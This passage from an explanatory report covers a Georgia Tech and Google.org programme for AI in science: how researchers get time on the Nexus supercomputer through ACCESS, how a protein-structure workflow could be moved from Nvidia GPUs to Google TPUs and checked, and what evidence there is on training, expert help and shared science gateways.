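Georgia Tech may keep up to 10% of Nexus for its own campus, and the rest is for researchers nationwide. It hasn't said whether the programme's outside teams will get any of its share. If they don't, they will have to apply through ACCESS like other researchers.

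Time on the machine is free for approved projects. ACCESS requires project leaders to be researchers or educators in the United States, at graduate-student level or above, with an email address from an eligible institution. Projects can be in any field, and researchers don't need a grant. Companies can apply if they publish their results. Retired and self-employed scientists lost their eligibility in 2025, when ACCESS adopted new NSF security rules.

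ACCESS's *Project Types* sets out four kinds of request:

| Type | Maximum credits | Proposal | Review | When to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Short overview | Eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Up to three pages | Scientific merit, by a panel | Any time |
| Maximize | None; awarded as time on specific machines | Up to ten pages | Scientific merit, by a panel | Twice a year |

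Only Accelerate and Maximize requests go to a panel, although Georgia Tech describes the process as peer-reviewed. A newcomer who wants to try Nexus can request an Explore project by submitting little more than a summary. ACCESS usually decides on requests for the three smaller project types within two weeks. It releases half the credits at the start and the rest after a progress report of no more than three pages.

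Researchers can use credits on any suitable machine in the system. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, one credit covers roughly an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, and an hour on a GPU takes more credits. The researcher asks to exchange credits for time on a particular machine. The university that runs it can approve, change or refuse the request, for example because the machine is too busy, so an approved project is not guaranteed a place on Nexus.

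The rate for exchanging ACCESS credits for time on Nexus doesn't seem to be public. If a GPU-hour took 100 credits, a new Explore project could start with 2,000 GPU-hours and get another 2,000 later. ACCESS has let providers change their rates with demand since March 2025, according to its *Announcements*, so the same credits may get less time if Nexus becomes popular. ACCESS lists the machine's ordinary processors separately, and these may suit projects that don't need GPUs.

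Maximize requests, which are for very large amounts of computing time, take longer. According to the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program*, researchers can apply from mid-December to the end of January for awards that start in April, and from mid-June to the end of July for awards that start in October. If ACCESS keeps to that calendar, the next application period will open in mid-December 2026. The panel judges each request without considering how much computing time is available. If the approved requests add up to far more than the machines can provide, ACCESS cuts large awards more than small ones and gives priority to projects with NSF grants.

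Few applicants seem to be turned down. In the autumn 2024 round, ACCESS received 91 Maximize proposals and awarded time to 90 projects, which got an average of 90% of what they had asked for. Demand may be higher now, especially for chips as new as the B200. But judging by those figures, more scientists probably miss out on national supercomputers because they haven't heard of ACCESS or don't have software that will run on the machines than because their proposals are rejected. The programme's technical support could help with both problems.

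Applications for Nexus should be open now. The portal still listed them as "opening soon" shortly before the October launch, but Georgia Tech then announced that it was opening the machine to researchers nationwide. Anyone who is unsure can apply for credits first, since those aren't tied to a single computer. ACCESS lets people use Explore projects to adapt software to a new machine, so the programme's tool builders could apply too.

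### How much computing time is there?

If all 464 GPUs ran all year without a break, they would provide:

464 × 8,760 hours ≈ 4.06 million GPU-hours

The 90% national share would be about 3.66 million GPU-hours, and Georgia Tech's 10% about 406,000. With the lower GPU count in the June listing, the national share would be about 3.41 million. These figures are upper limits, because maintenance, breakdowns and gaps between jobs reduce the hours used.

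They also count the two kinds of GPU equally. The B200s provide only about 1.12 million of the hours, of which 1.01 million are in the national share. A team that trained a model on all 128 B200s for 30 days would use about 92,000 hours, or 9% of that share. Nexus can therefore support only a few very large training projects each year.

Smaller projects use much less. Zwicky Transient Facility's *ACCESS allocation management* includes an astronomical survey's request for 5,000 GPU-hours on Expanse, an older supercomputer, to analyse about 56 million light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes over time. At a quarter of a second each, that would take about 3,900 hours, and some of the data needed extra memory. The same request would take up about 0.14% of Nexus's national share, which could in theory cover around 730 such requests a year. The analysis would probably need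 fewer hours on newer chips.

Projects that win Maximize awards are much bigger. The 90 projects in the autumn 2024 round received more than 4 million GPU-hours, an average of about 44,000 each. Some may have used only ordinary processors, which would make the average for GPU projects higher. A project of 44,000 GPU-hours would take 1.2% of Nexus's national share.

If each of the programme's roughly 45 groups used 5,000 GPU-hours in the same year, they would need 225,000 hours, or 6% of the national share. At 44,000 hours each, they would need about 2 million, or more than half. Nexus is large enough for the programme if most groups have modest needs, as first-time users usually do. It would be too small if many of them wanted to train large models, because it must also serve the rest of the country and contribute to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an NSF-led effort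 to share AI computing and data. Some of that demand may go to Horizon, a more powerful NSF-funded supercomputer in Texas that opened to early users in November (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*).

### What will Google provide?

Neither Georgia Tech nor Google.org seems to have confirmed that "Google's advanced AI computing technology" means TPUs, though it probably does.

The best evidence that the programme will offer TPUs is its emphasis on tools that work across different computing systems. Georgia Tech says Nexus and Google's technology will together make these tools possible. Nexus uses Nvidia GPUs. If Google were also offering Nvidia GPUs, moving tools between the two systems would be fairly simple, but TPUs need different underlying software.

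But Google often supports researchers in ways that aren't tied to TPUs. Google Cloud (2026) committed $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits to researchers in the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to speed up American science with AI. Tokens pay for the use of Google's AI models, while credits can pay for many kinds of computing. Google's $450,000 in awards to engineers at the University of Southern California in spring 2026 also came with access to advanced computing systems, but USC Viterbi's *Google Awards $450,000 to ISE Epstein Department researchers* (2026) doesn't name the chips either.

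Academics can already get TPU time from Google in two main ways. One is the TPU Research Cloud, which lends TPUs free to researchers who apply online. In 2025, access often lasted 30 days at first, though researchers could ask for more time. Google expected them to share their work through papers, open-source code or other public writing, and to give feedback on the chips. Storage and other cloud services cost extra. Google could take back some of the TPUs at short notice, so long jobs had to save their progress regularly.

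The other way is through Google Cloud research credits, which in 2025 were worth up to $5,000 for faculty members and $1,000 for doctoral students. Researchers could spend them on TPUs, GPUs or other cloud services. Google may have changed the terms of either scheme since then.

Both schemes are good for trying out an idea, but less suitable for a tool that dozens of institutions will use for years. A laboratory is unlikely to rebuild its analysis around TPUs if its free access might end in a month. The programme could do better by guaranteeing TPU time for all three years and covering storage. That would also give its developers a good reason to make the shared tools run on TPUs. Georgia Tech and Google.org haven't said how much time researchers will get, how long their access will last or who will pay when it ends.

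## Why do AI tools built for one computer fail on another, and how can they be made to run on both?

An AI tool needs a particular kind of chip, a compiler to turn its code into that chip's instructions, and a machine with the right files, libraries and login rules. Any of these can cause problems when someone moves the tool to another computer. Moving from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs became much easier in October 2026, when Google and Meta released free software for doing so, but they have tested it mostly on popular AI models rather than scientific workflows.

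Georgia Tech hasn't named any of its 15 tools, so this example is hypothetical. It uses protein-structure prediction because ARTISAN already has software for it. Suppose a biologist wants to know the three-dimensional shape of a protein made of 191 amino acids, or residues. An open model called ESMFold can predict the shape from the sequence alone. In *A Composable and Modular Framework for Protein Structure Prediction on HPC*, Vennamreddy, Virani and colleagues (2026) ran ESMFold on a protein of this length in less than 30 seconds, using one Nvidia GPU on a Georgia Tech campus cluster. Suppose the biologist has this workflow running on Nexus and wants to run it on TPUs too.

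### How the chips differ

AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A GPU spreads this work over thousands of small arithmetic units, arranged in groups that can follow different instructions at the same time. It also has special circuits for matrices, but it is flexible enough to handle sorting, searching and other irregular work fairly well.

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a few large grids of multipliers. Numbers pass from one multiplier to the next, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. This is very efficient for large matrices but much less efficient for irregular work. TPUs also have a second kind of unit for looking up scattered data, as Basile, Ko and colleagues explain in *TorchTPU* (2026).

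The grids in current TPUs are most efficient with matrices 128 or 256 numbers wide. Basile and colleagues, engineers at Google, often see models that split part of their work into pieces 64 numbers wide, which fill only half the width of a 128-wide grid.

ESMFold has this problem. The part that processes the protein sequence represents each residue with 2,560 numbers and divides them among 40 attention heads, which compare residues with one another. Each head gets 64 numbers, and changing that number requires retraining the model.

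The loss should still be small for this protein. For each residue, each layer of the sequence reader does about 12 × 2,560² ≈ 79 million multiplications using learned weight matrices whose sides are multiples of 256. The attention heads add only about 2 × 191 × 2,560 ≈ 1 million. The loss may be larger in later stages of ESMFold, which work on pairs of residues.

### Code that assumes an Nvidia chip

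Programmers control Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's own programming platform, and CUDA code doesn't run on TPUs. Kernels are small programs that carry out single operations on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices.

Most scientists write Python with a framework and never write a kernel. The framework is usually PyTorch, which began at Meta, or JAX, which comes from Google. When a program includes a multiplication, PyTorch selects a ready-made kernel for the chip in use. In principle, the same program can run on any chip that has a full set of kernels.

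Many programs name CUDA directly, for example in the line that moves a model onto the chip, but this is easy to change. Handwritten kernels that speed up one model are a bigger obstacle, and protein models often have them. *MegaFold*, from the Supercomputing System AI Lab, describes how training models like AlphaFold 3 repeatedly launches demanding operations. The lab wrote faster kernels for these operations in Triton, a language mainly for GPUs.

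TorchTPU, Google's new software for running PyTorch on TPUs, does not use Triton, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. A programmer moving a model with Triton kernels to TPUs would have to rewrite the kernels in another language, such as Google's Pallas, or replace them with ordinary PyTorch operations, which would make the program slower.

Tuned code can differ even within Nexus, which has two types of GPU, the B200 and the RTX 6000 Blackwell. For protein models, NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists a different set of kernels for each, but plain PyTorch runs on both.

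The biologist's model, ESMFold, is easier to move because the version Vennamreddy and colleagues used comes from Hugging Face's popular Transformers library and is written in ordinary PyTorch. The team also ran Boltz-2, another open protein model, which would be harder to move because it needs compiled C++ components and normally compiles some CUDA code as it runs. Boltz-2 still worked on the team's Nvidia H100 GPUs with the CUDA compilation switched off, so that simpler setup is probably the version to start from when moving it to TPUs.

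### What a compiler can and can't do

*Retriever* (2026), a robotics paper, observes that portability often comes from moving complexity out of individual applications and into a compiler. For TPUs, that compiler is XLA.

With TorchTPU, a tool called Dynamo first records the operations in a PyTorch program as a graph. TorchTPU then translates the graph into StableHLO, a language that describes the mathematics without tying it to one chip. XLA merges neighbouring operations, so that fewer intermediate results go to memory and back, and produces instructions for the TPU. XLA can also produce instructions for Nvidia GPUs. JAX programs always go through XLA, so they tend to move between TPUs and Nvidia GPUs more easily.

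The process fails if a program contains an operation that nobody has written a translation for. It can also become very slow if array sizes keep changing, because XLA works best when every size is known in advance. If the biologist predicts the shape of a protein with 191 residues and then one with 205, XLA may have to compile the program again.

The usual solution is to pad each input to one of a few standard lengths. AlphaFold 3 does this, and its help text, posted by Kyoto University, lists standard lengths of 256, 512, 768 and so on, up to 5,120. A protein of 191 residues would be padded to 256. The model then handles 256² = 65,536 pairs of positions instead of 191² = 36,481, or about 80% more, but one compilation works for all proteins of up to 256 residues. The program must also make the model ignore the padding. TorchTPU now lets programmers set limits within which a size may vary,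 which reduces the need to recompile, according to Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU*.

Some array sizes depend on the program's results. If a program keeps only the residues with a confidence score above 70, XLA can't determine in advance how many there will be. A programmer can often avoid this by keeping all 191 residues and marking the unwanted ones.

XLA can also produce a program that runs but gives wrong answers. Google DeepMind's *Known Issues* warns that AlphaFold 3 predicts obviously bad structures, with residues clashing, on an older generation of Nvidia GPUs that includes the V100. Turning off one of XLA's optimisation steps fixes the problem. An earlier version of *Known Issues* linked the fault to the conversion of numbers from a 16-bit format to a 32-bit one. The fault appeared even though the scientific code was the same on every chip and all the chips came from one manufacturer.

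Using XLA doesn't guarantee that a tool will run on TPUs either. AlphaFold 3 uses JAX, and both came from Google, yet the published version needs an Nvidia GPU, according to *Installation and Running Your First Prediction*. AlphaFold 3's help text lists three attention kernels. The two fast ones need a recent Nvidia GPU, while the XLA version works on a wider range of GPUs and would be the natural place to start when adapting the tool for TPUs.

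### How much breaks in practice?

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to measure these losses. The team chose more than 60 functions from each of three frameworks, including PyTorch and JAX. Some were among the 20 most used, and the team picked the rest at random from both common and rare ones. They then ran the frameworks' own tests for each function on a GPU and a TPU.

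On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. In JAX, only 3% failed on the TPU and 2% on the GPU. Missing kernels were the most common cause of failure across the frameworks. In PyTorch, more than 30% of failures involved number types that the device didn't support properly. For example, PyTorch could report that it was storing 64-bit numbers on the TPU when it was using 32-bit ones, which could seriously affect a physical simulation.

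Speed was a bigger problem. Among PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. A sorting function slowed from 0.16 milliseconds to 948 milliseconds, a factor of about 6,000. A convolution, which is mostly matrix multiplication, slowed from 46 milliseconds to 67 milliseconds. In JAX, 91.8% of functions were faster on the TPU.

These figures exaggerate the slowdown for a typical user. Mince and colleagues timed short, single functions, so fixed overhead such as compiling and moving data made up a large share of the measured time. A long training run would spread that overhead over many steps. They also used a 2022 version of PyTorch and chips that are now several generations old. But JAX was tested on the same TPU, so the contrast between its results and PyTorch's is good evidence that most of the trouble came from the software.

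Google's own engineers agreed that the software was poor. One of them, Lee Howes, told The Stack that getting access to TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult". The earlier software, PyTorch/XLA, dated from 2020. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), it required programmers to mark which parts of their code to compile, compiled slowly and couldn't run operations one by one as PyTorch normally does.

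TorchTPU is its replacement. In April 2026, *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026) reported a test of 4,315 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Of these, 2,968 (68.8%) ran on both an ordinary processor and a TPU. Missing operations stopped 289 models, bugs stopped 19, and the other 1,039 had problems with their scripts, the test system or the models themselves. Excluding these 1,039, the success rate was about 91%. Only 14 missing operations caused all 289 failures, so adding a few operations could fix many models at once.

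By the October release, TorchTPU supported about 450 operations, and the team had checked that it could run the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Many programs need only one change, which is to replace "cuda" with "tpu" in the line that moves the model onto the chip. This is much better than in 2023, so scientists who gave up on TPUs after reading The Grand Illusion have reason to try them again.

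But a model that runs may still run slowly. Van Greunen and colleagues timed one training step of a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, on one TPU. It took 0.64 seconds when TorchTPU handled one operation at a time (now the default), 0.29 seconds when it grouped operations automatically, and 0.047 seconds when it compiled the whole model. With only the one-word change, a scientist's program could therefore take nearly 14 times as long as it would if compiled. Simpson acknowledges that reaching a TPU's top speed takes more than that change.

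The tests also provide little evidence about scientific models. The models that Simpson names handle text, sound and images, not proteins. Outside testers have started with language models too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tested one large language model and found strong early results for TorchTPU against Nvidia's latest GPUs. ESMFold should benefit from this work because much of it resembles a language model and Google tests the library it comes from. But a model that a laboratory wrote for its own microscope won't be among the popular downloads chosen for testing.

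### Files, queues and logins

A workflow can fail on a new computer even if the chip is the same. Vennamreddy and colleagues ran into several such problems on the campus cluster:

- ESMFold's weights take up 8.4 gigabytes, which can exceed the space that a user gets in their home directory. The team moved them to temporary storage.
- Python could pick up other packages that the user had installed earlier, so the team told it to ignore them.
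- Boltz-2 depends on a chemistry library that could crash if two package managers had installed parts of the system. The team had to fix some versions and install others without their usual dependencies.

These problems have nothing to do with proteins, but even an experienced programmer can spend days on them, and a biologist might give up.

Containers solve much of the problem because they package a program with its libraries. *A User-oriented Portable, Reproducible, and Scalable Software Ecosystem* (2026) identifies containers as the common building block of systems that let scientists run the same software on supercomputers and in the cloud. However, a container for Nexus would include Nvidia's CUDA libraries, which are useless on a TPU. ARTISAN would need to build a second container from much the same recipe, with TorchTPU instead of the CUDA libraries.

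Containers also leave out most of the data. The command for running AlphaFold 3 in a container must give the paths to four folders on the host computer, for the inputs, results, learned weights and protein databases. If any path is wrong on the new machine, the run fails. The databases need up to a terabyte of disk space. Copying a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at a steady 10 gigabits per second, but more than two hours at 1 gigabit per second, which may be all a small college has. ESMFold doesn't search these databases, so the biologist can skip copying them.

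Splitting AlphaFold 3 between two machines would make sense. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the database search uses only ordinary processors and can run on a computer with no GPU. A good shared workflow would run the search there and send only the result to the expensive GPU. The workflow couldn't include the model's weights, though, because Google decides who may have them and requires each user to get them directly from the company.

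Users may also have to request chips differently. Nexus schedules jobs with Slurm, a program many supercomputers use to decide which job runs next, and users have to write a Slurm script for each job. Google's guides for large TPU jobs use Kubernetes and Ray instead. Unless someone had built software to hide the difference, the biologist would need to learn a second way to request chips and a second set of storage rules, and keep a second login.

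### ARTISAN's software and the path of one job

ARTISAN's team has worked for years to hide such differences between computers. Apache Airavata sends jobs to remote computers. Its main parts manage jobs and workflows, security, data, and metadata (the record of what a file is and where it came from), according to *A Multi-Protocol, Secure, and Dynamic Data Storage Integration Framework* (2021). One shared installation can serve many science gateways, so communities don't each have to run their own.

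Custos handles logins and permissions. Cybershuttle, the part researchers see, links their own computers with campus, cloud and national ones, according to Georgia Tech. Yasith Jayawardana, one of its developers, works on letting scientists use supercomputers from the editor where they already write code.

VizFold began as an exploratory project to show how protein models reach their predictions, and its software saves data from inside ESMFold and Boltz-2 as they run. *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, co-written by project members Hayes and Krishnan, tested which parts of a similar model matter most. Some parts were important for nearly all proteins, while the importance of others varied, in several cases with the protein's length.

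ARTISAN hasn't published a complete route for a protein job on Nexus, but based on what each system does, it could work like this:

1. The biologist opens a notebook or code editor on a laptop, chooses the ESMFold workflow in Cybershuttle and pastes in the protein sequence.
2. Custos confirms the biologist's identity and checks that they belong to a project with time on Nexus.
3. Airavata writes a Slurm script that sets the container, the number of GPUs, the time limit and the project to charge.
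4. Airavata copies the sequence to Nexus and submits the job.
5. When a GPU is free, Slurm starts the container. ESMFold predicts the structure, and VizFold's code saves data from the model's layers.
6. Airavata copies the results back to the biologist and records the software and settings that produced them.

To send the same job to a TPU, the team would mainly have to change steps 3 to 5. Airavata would need to start a TPU machine in Google Cloud, run the other container on it and shut it down afterwards, since cloud customers usually pay for a machine until it is shut down. Someone would also have to connect the project's members to a Google account that can be billed for the time. The 2021 paper lists commercial clouds among the resources a gateway may have to connect, but ARTISAN doesn't seem to have announced a connection to TPUs.

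Other teams have built similar systems. *Delivering Science as a Service* (2026) describes one at NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, that lets researchers log in through a web page instead of the usual secure shell or private network, then opens a notebook with the software already installed. *PegasusAI Studio* uses CILogon, a service that lets researchers sign in with an existing account, typically from their university.

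### Moving the protein workflow to TPUs

For ESMFold, the work would probably look like this:

| Part of the workflow | What happens on TPUs |
|---|---|
| Protein sequence, learned weights, format of the results | No change |
| Code that defines the model | Little change beyond "cuda" to "tpu" |
| Proteins of different lengths | Add padding or set size limits |
| VizFold's code for saving internal data | Test, and probably revise |
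| Container | Build a second version with TPU libraries |
| Job script, file paths and storage | Rewrite for Google Cloud |
| Hand-written GPU kernels | None in this version of ESMFold; rewrite or remove in tools that have them |

VizFold's code could take longer to adapt than the model. It attaches to internal parts of Hugging Face's Transformers library, and Vennamreddy and colleagues set it to use version 4.38.2 of that library. Google Cloud's instructions for putting these models on TPUs are for version 5. The older version may work if the programmer moves the model onto the TPU manually, but upgrading could break VizFold's attachments. The team has already had to allow for differences between versions.

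Basile and colleagues recommend getting a model to run correctly before trying to make it fast. The biologist's programmer could first run ESMFold one operation at a time, then compile it, and then look for slow spots. An AI coding agent could do much of this. Google offers a set of agents that find unsupported operations, diagnose crashes and write TPU kernels, although they are still in preview and focus on language models and similar systems. If agents make the rewriting easier, checking the results will take up a larger share of the programme's effort.

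Moving the job isn't worth doing for one protein, because Nexus can probably finish it in under a minute. It makes more sense for 100,000 proteins, which at 30 seconds each would take about 833 GPU-hours, or rather less if the program loaded the model only once. Moving the job could also help when Nexus has a long queue, or when a laboratory has free TPU time and no GPUs.

### Checking that the results agree

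ESMFold has no random steps, and Vennamreddy and colleagues got identical files when they repeated a run on the same system. A GPU and a TPU still won't give exactly the same numbers, because computers round as they calculate, and the two chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, which affects the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. TPU programs also often use a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits.

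So the biologist has to decide how much difference is acceptable. A sensible way is to run the same 50 proteins on both types of GPU in Nexus, where the tool already works, and measure how much the predictions vary. If the TPU's predictions differ from the GPUs' by about as much, there is little reason to worry.

The usual measure is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). After laying one predicted structure over the other as closely as possible, the program measures the distance *d* between the two positions of each atom and calculates:

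RMSD = √(sum of all *d*² ÷ number of atoms)

An RMSD of a few hundredths of an ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) would be too small to matter to most biologists. A difference of several ångströms in a region predicted with high confidence would mean something had gone wrong. Floppy regions need more tolerance, because their predictions are less certain and small rounding differences can grow.

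If the structures differ, VizFold could help a programmer find out why. It can save data from all 36 layers of ESMFold's sequence reader, so the programmer could compare the GPU and TPU runs layer by layer and find where they first diverge. VizFold's developers built it to explain predictions, but the same files would also work for finding faults. One of Google's agents makes a similar comparison, using an ordinary processor as the reference.

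An ordinary processor is slow but good enough for a few test cases. UCSF's *Making OpenFold Structure Predictions in ChimeraX* reports that OpenFold 3, a related model, takes 1.5 hours for 900 residues on an Intel processor, and that the time should grow with the square of the length. By that scaling, 191 residues would take about four minutes.

The test proteins should include lengths around a padding limit, such as 255, 256 and 257, where mistakes are most likely to appear. Some should have shapes that laboratories have already measured, because two chips can produce the same wrong result. Nexus needs these checks too. According to the AlphaFold 3 installation guide, Google DeepMind has verified the model's numerical accuracy on A100 and H100 GPUs, and Nexus has neither type.

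Boltz-2 needs a different test because it builds a structure from random noise. Even with the same starting number, or seed, its final coordinates may vary between runs, so a single pair of predictions could differ a lot when both chips were working properly. The biologist would have to make perhaps 20 predictions on each chip and compare how widely the structures in each group vary and how many are physically impossible.

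## Do training, expert help and shared software get more scientists using AI?

Of the programme's three main methods, shared software has the best record of bringing in users, and short training courses have the weakest. Scientists who get help from expert programmers say it saves them a lot of time, but the evidence is mostly their own estimates. Most studies cover scientific computing in general rather than AI, because efforts to spread AI among scientists are recent.

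### Short computing courses

The closest precedent for the training is The Carpentries, a non-profit whose two-day workshops teach researchers to program and manage data. More than 34,000 people had attended by 2018. *Short-format Workshops Build Skills and Confidence for Researchers to Work with Data* (Jordan, Corvellec and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of former participants, most of whom had taken a workshop at least three months earlier. About 66% said they now used programming to automate repetitive tasks, and 15% said they weren't using the tools they had learned. The share who used such tools every day was 14.5 percentage points higher than before the workshops.

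These figures come from 504 replies to a survey emailed to nearly 9,200 addresses. Many of the emails never arrived, so the true response rate is unknown. The Carpentries (2017) warned that people with good experiences may be more likely to answer. If nobody else on the list had kept automating tasks, the share would be 3% rather than 66%, and the real figure is presumably somewhere in between. Participants also described their earlier habits from memory. There was no comparison group, and a doctoral student would probably program more as their research progressed even without a workshop.

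In a later survey by The Carpentries (2020), about a quarter of respondents said a workshop had contributed to a paper, thesis or grant proposal. The survey had only 263 responses, mostly from people who had attended a workshop within the past six months.

Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null Effects of Boot Camps and Short-Format Training for PhD Students*, followed 294 life science students at 53 US institutions and compared those who had attended a boot camp or summer programme at the start of their PhD with those who had not. These courses lasted up to several weeks and covered data analysis, writing and academic life. The team surveyed the students and graded their papers, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on 115 measures.

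The Carpentries disagreed that this showed short courses were useless. In *When Do Workshops Work?*, Word (2017) points out that only 48 of the 294 students had attended one. The courses also had different aims, so averaging their results could hide one that taught statistics well. PhD students usually take longer classes later, so those who missed a short course can catch up, but a working scientist may never get that chance.

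The size of the group matters a great deal. For a comparison of 48 students with 246, the standard error is:

√(1/48 + 1/246) ≈ 0.16 standard deviations

A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations on a single measure, enough to lift an average student above two-thirds of the others. It would often miss smaller differences, especially if the team used a stricter threshold because it was testing 115 measures. The study is therefore good evidence against large, general benefits from these boot camps, but not against small or specialised ones.

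Online courses may suit busy scientists better. In *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners' abilities*, Hartman, Payton and colleagues (2025) tested self-paced modules that each took an hour or less. They published their hypotheses in advance and surveyed two groups of researchers before and after the training. On a four-point scale, self-rated ability rose by 0.84 points in the first group and 0.62 in the second. Only 52% of the first group and 61% of the second completed both surveys, and there was again no comparison group. People who finished more modules improved only slightly more than others, which is surprising if the modules caused the gains.

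### AI courses for researchers

AI courses have even less follow-up. *Building AI competence in the healthcare workforce* (Davidson, Jose and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop for biomedical researchers and clinicians in Florida. Ninety people attended, 41 answered a survey afterwards and six answered another about nine months later. The 41 reported that they had learned a lot, but six replies are too few to show much about lasting use.

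Other evaluations stop at the end of the course, so they don't show whether participants went on to use AI in their research. *Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026) covers training at North Carolina State University that reached more than 330 people in about two years, slightly more than Georgia Tech's target. It reports that beginners moved up a scale of AI literacy within two days, judging by their behavior during the training. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) relies on ratings from 26 students, nearly all of whom found AI tools very useful for understanding complex papers. In *Developing an AI Course for Synthetic Chemistry Students* (2025), the number of students who said they were "very likely" to use AI in their research rose from one to eight.

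Self-reports are a particular problem with AI, because the people least able to check its work may be the most impressed by it. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, surveyed 868 scientists who write programs. Those who had less experience, or who less often used practices such as testing and code review, tended to feel that AI made them more productive. Beginners may really gain more, since they have more to learn. But O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some scientists judge their productivity by how much code they produce, not by whether they have checked it.

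The best evidence on later use comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, the experiment in which randomly chosen scientists received AI criticism of their manuscripts. The researchers ran the abstracts of authors' papers from the following 12 months through an AI detector rather than asking whether they had used AI. Among authors who had shown little sign of AI use before, the estimated AI-written share of the text was 15.0% for those who had received the criticism and 14.2% for those who hadn't. A single email therefore raised their use by about 5% in relative terms.

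The increase was clearest among authors early in their careers or with less-cited work, and the programme hopes to reach many people like them. But authors in English-speaking countries showed no clear increase. Much of the effect may have come from people who wanted help with their English, and few of the programme's trainees in the United States will want that. A course could also do far more than one email, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much training would achieve.

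Georgia Tech hasn't said how long its courses will last. Word accepts that people learn more when the same hours of teaching are spread over several weeks, and recommends short courses mainly where longer ones aren't practical. For Georgia Tech, a two-day workshop followed by several online sessions might be a good compromise, especially if participants worked on their own data between sessions.

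### Help from experts

The programme's technical support closely resembles that of XSEDE, the NSF-funded service that ACCESS replaced in September 2022. Research teams could apply for an expert's time in the same way as for computer time. XSEDE then assigned staff to the project, typically for several months of work, to solve difficult software problems.

Stewart, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Use of accounting concepts to study research*, tried to work out whether XSEDE was worth its cost of about $23 million a year. Its services were free, so they compared what the services would have cost on the open market with what XSEDE spent:

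return = market value of services ÷ cost of providing them

The result was 1.87 with cautious prices and 3.24 with the best prices available. The cautious calculation used the hourly price of a Microsoft Excel course as the value of supercomputer training.

Expert help had no market price, so the evaluators asked recipients how many months of work it had saved them and multiplied this by the monthly cost of XSEDE's staff. If a team overestimated the time saved, the calculated return went up. Stewart and colleagues generally set aside the question of what would have happened without XSEDE. One of them, John Towns, had led XSEDE. *Exchanging Best Practices and Tools for Supporting Computational and Data-Intensive Research* (2021) cites an XSEDE study with a similar result, which found that an hour of an expert's time could save a scientist about four hours.

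A fourfold saving is plausible, because an expert may already have solved the same problem for someone else. But the people in these studies already wanted to use a supercomputer and knew how to ask for help. The same is true of the 700 people surveyed in *Cyberinfrastructure value* (2022), 63% of whom said they couldn't have completed their funded work without XSEDE's resources. The survey shows how much existing users depended on XSEDE, but not whether expert help brings in new ones.

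This kind of help takes a lot of staff time. If each of the 30 or so supported teams got three months of an engineer's time, the programme would need 2.5 full-time engineers for three years. Doing the same for the 15 funded projects would raise that to 3.75 engineers, more than half of ARTISAN's team of seven. The programme could offer each team less time, but XSEDE's results come mostly from long projects and may not apply to help given over a few video calls.

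Another Georgia Tech group, the Center for Scientific Software Engineering, does similar work. It opened in late 2021 and has $11 million from Schmidt Sciences, the non-profit organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Its research software engineers, professional programmers who build and maintain software for scientists, write open-source tools for people inside and outside the university. Some came from Microsoft and Amazon. The centre is one of four that Schmidt Sciences supports, according to Georgia Tech.

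The centre shows that Georgia Tech can hire experienced engineers to work on scientific software. It is weaker evidence that such tools spread, because Georgia Tech describes the centre's staff and aims but gives no figures for how many scientists use its tools. The centre has also partnered with Tech AI, the university's AI hub, to turn research into products for industry. Pascal Van Hentenryck, who directs Tech AI, valued being able to use an existing team instead of building one. The Google.org programme could benefit in the same way, although Georgia Tech hasn't said whether the centre will take part.

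### Shared software

Science gateways are the best evidence that easier software attracts more scientists. White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024) counted the people who ran jobs on national computers between September 2022 and December 2023 in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*. Gateways served 35,185 people, about three times the 11,524 who ran jobs without one. The count is rough because it includes some people twice and omits users whom gateways didn't report, but the gap is large.

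Most gateway users needed little computing time. They used 3% of the total, an average of about 3,500 credits each, which is roughly a hundredth of the average for other users. An Explore project of 400,000 credits could cover about 115 such users. The programme could therefore support many occasional users without using much of Nexus's capacity.

However, most of the 25 gateways had few users or didn't report any:

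| Gateway | Main use | Users |
|---|---|---|
| I-TASSER | Predicting protein structures | 17,577 |
| CIPRES | Building evolutionary trees | 12,180 |
| COSMIC2 | Processing electron microscope images | 3,123 |
| ChemCompute | Teaching and research in chemistry | 1,873 |
| Eight others | Various | About 430 in total |
| Thirteen others | Various | Not reported |

I-TASSER and CIPRES had 85% of the reported users. Each performs a task that many biologists need done, and both had been available for more than ten years. The eight small gateways that reported user numbers averaged about 54 users each.

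If Georgia Tech's 15 tools follow this pattern, one or two will get most of the use. That might be enough to meet the target, since a single popular tool can reach 25 institutions. Finding out which tasks many scientists struggle with would probably be more useful than making sure there are 15 tools. The programme may also need more than three years to build a user base.

White and colleagues don't report separate figures for the gateways that use SciGaP, ARTISAN's own platform, so it's unclear from their data how many users SciGaP has attracted. ARTISAN could publish how many people have used each gateway and how many came back.

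### Who will maintain the tools?

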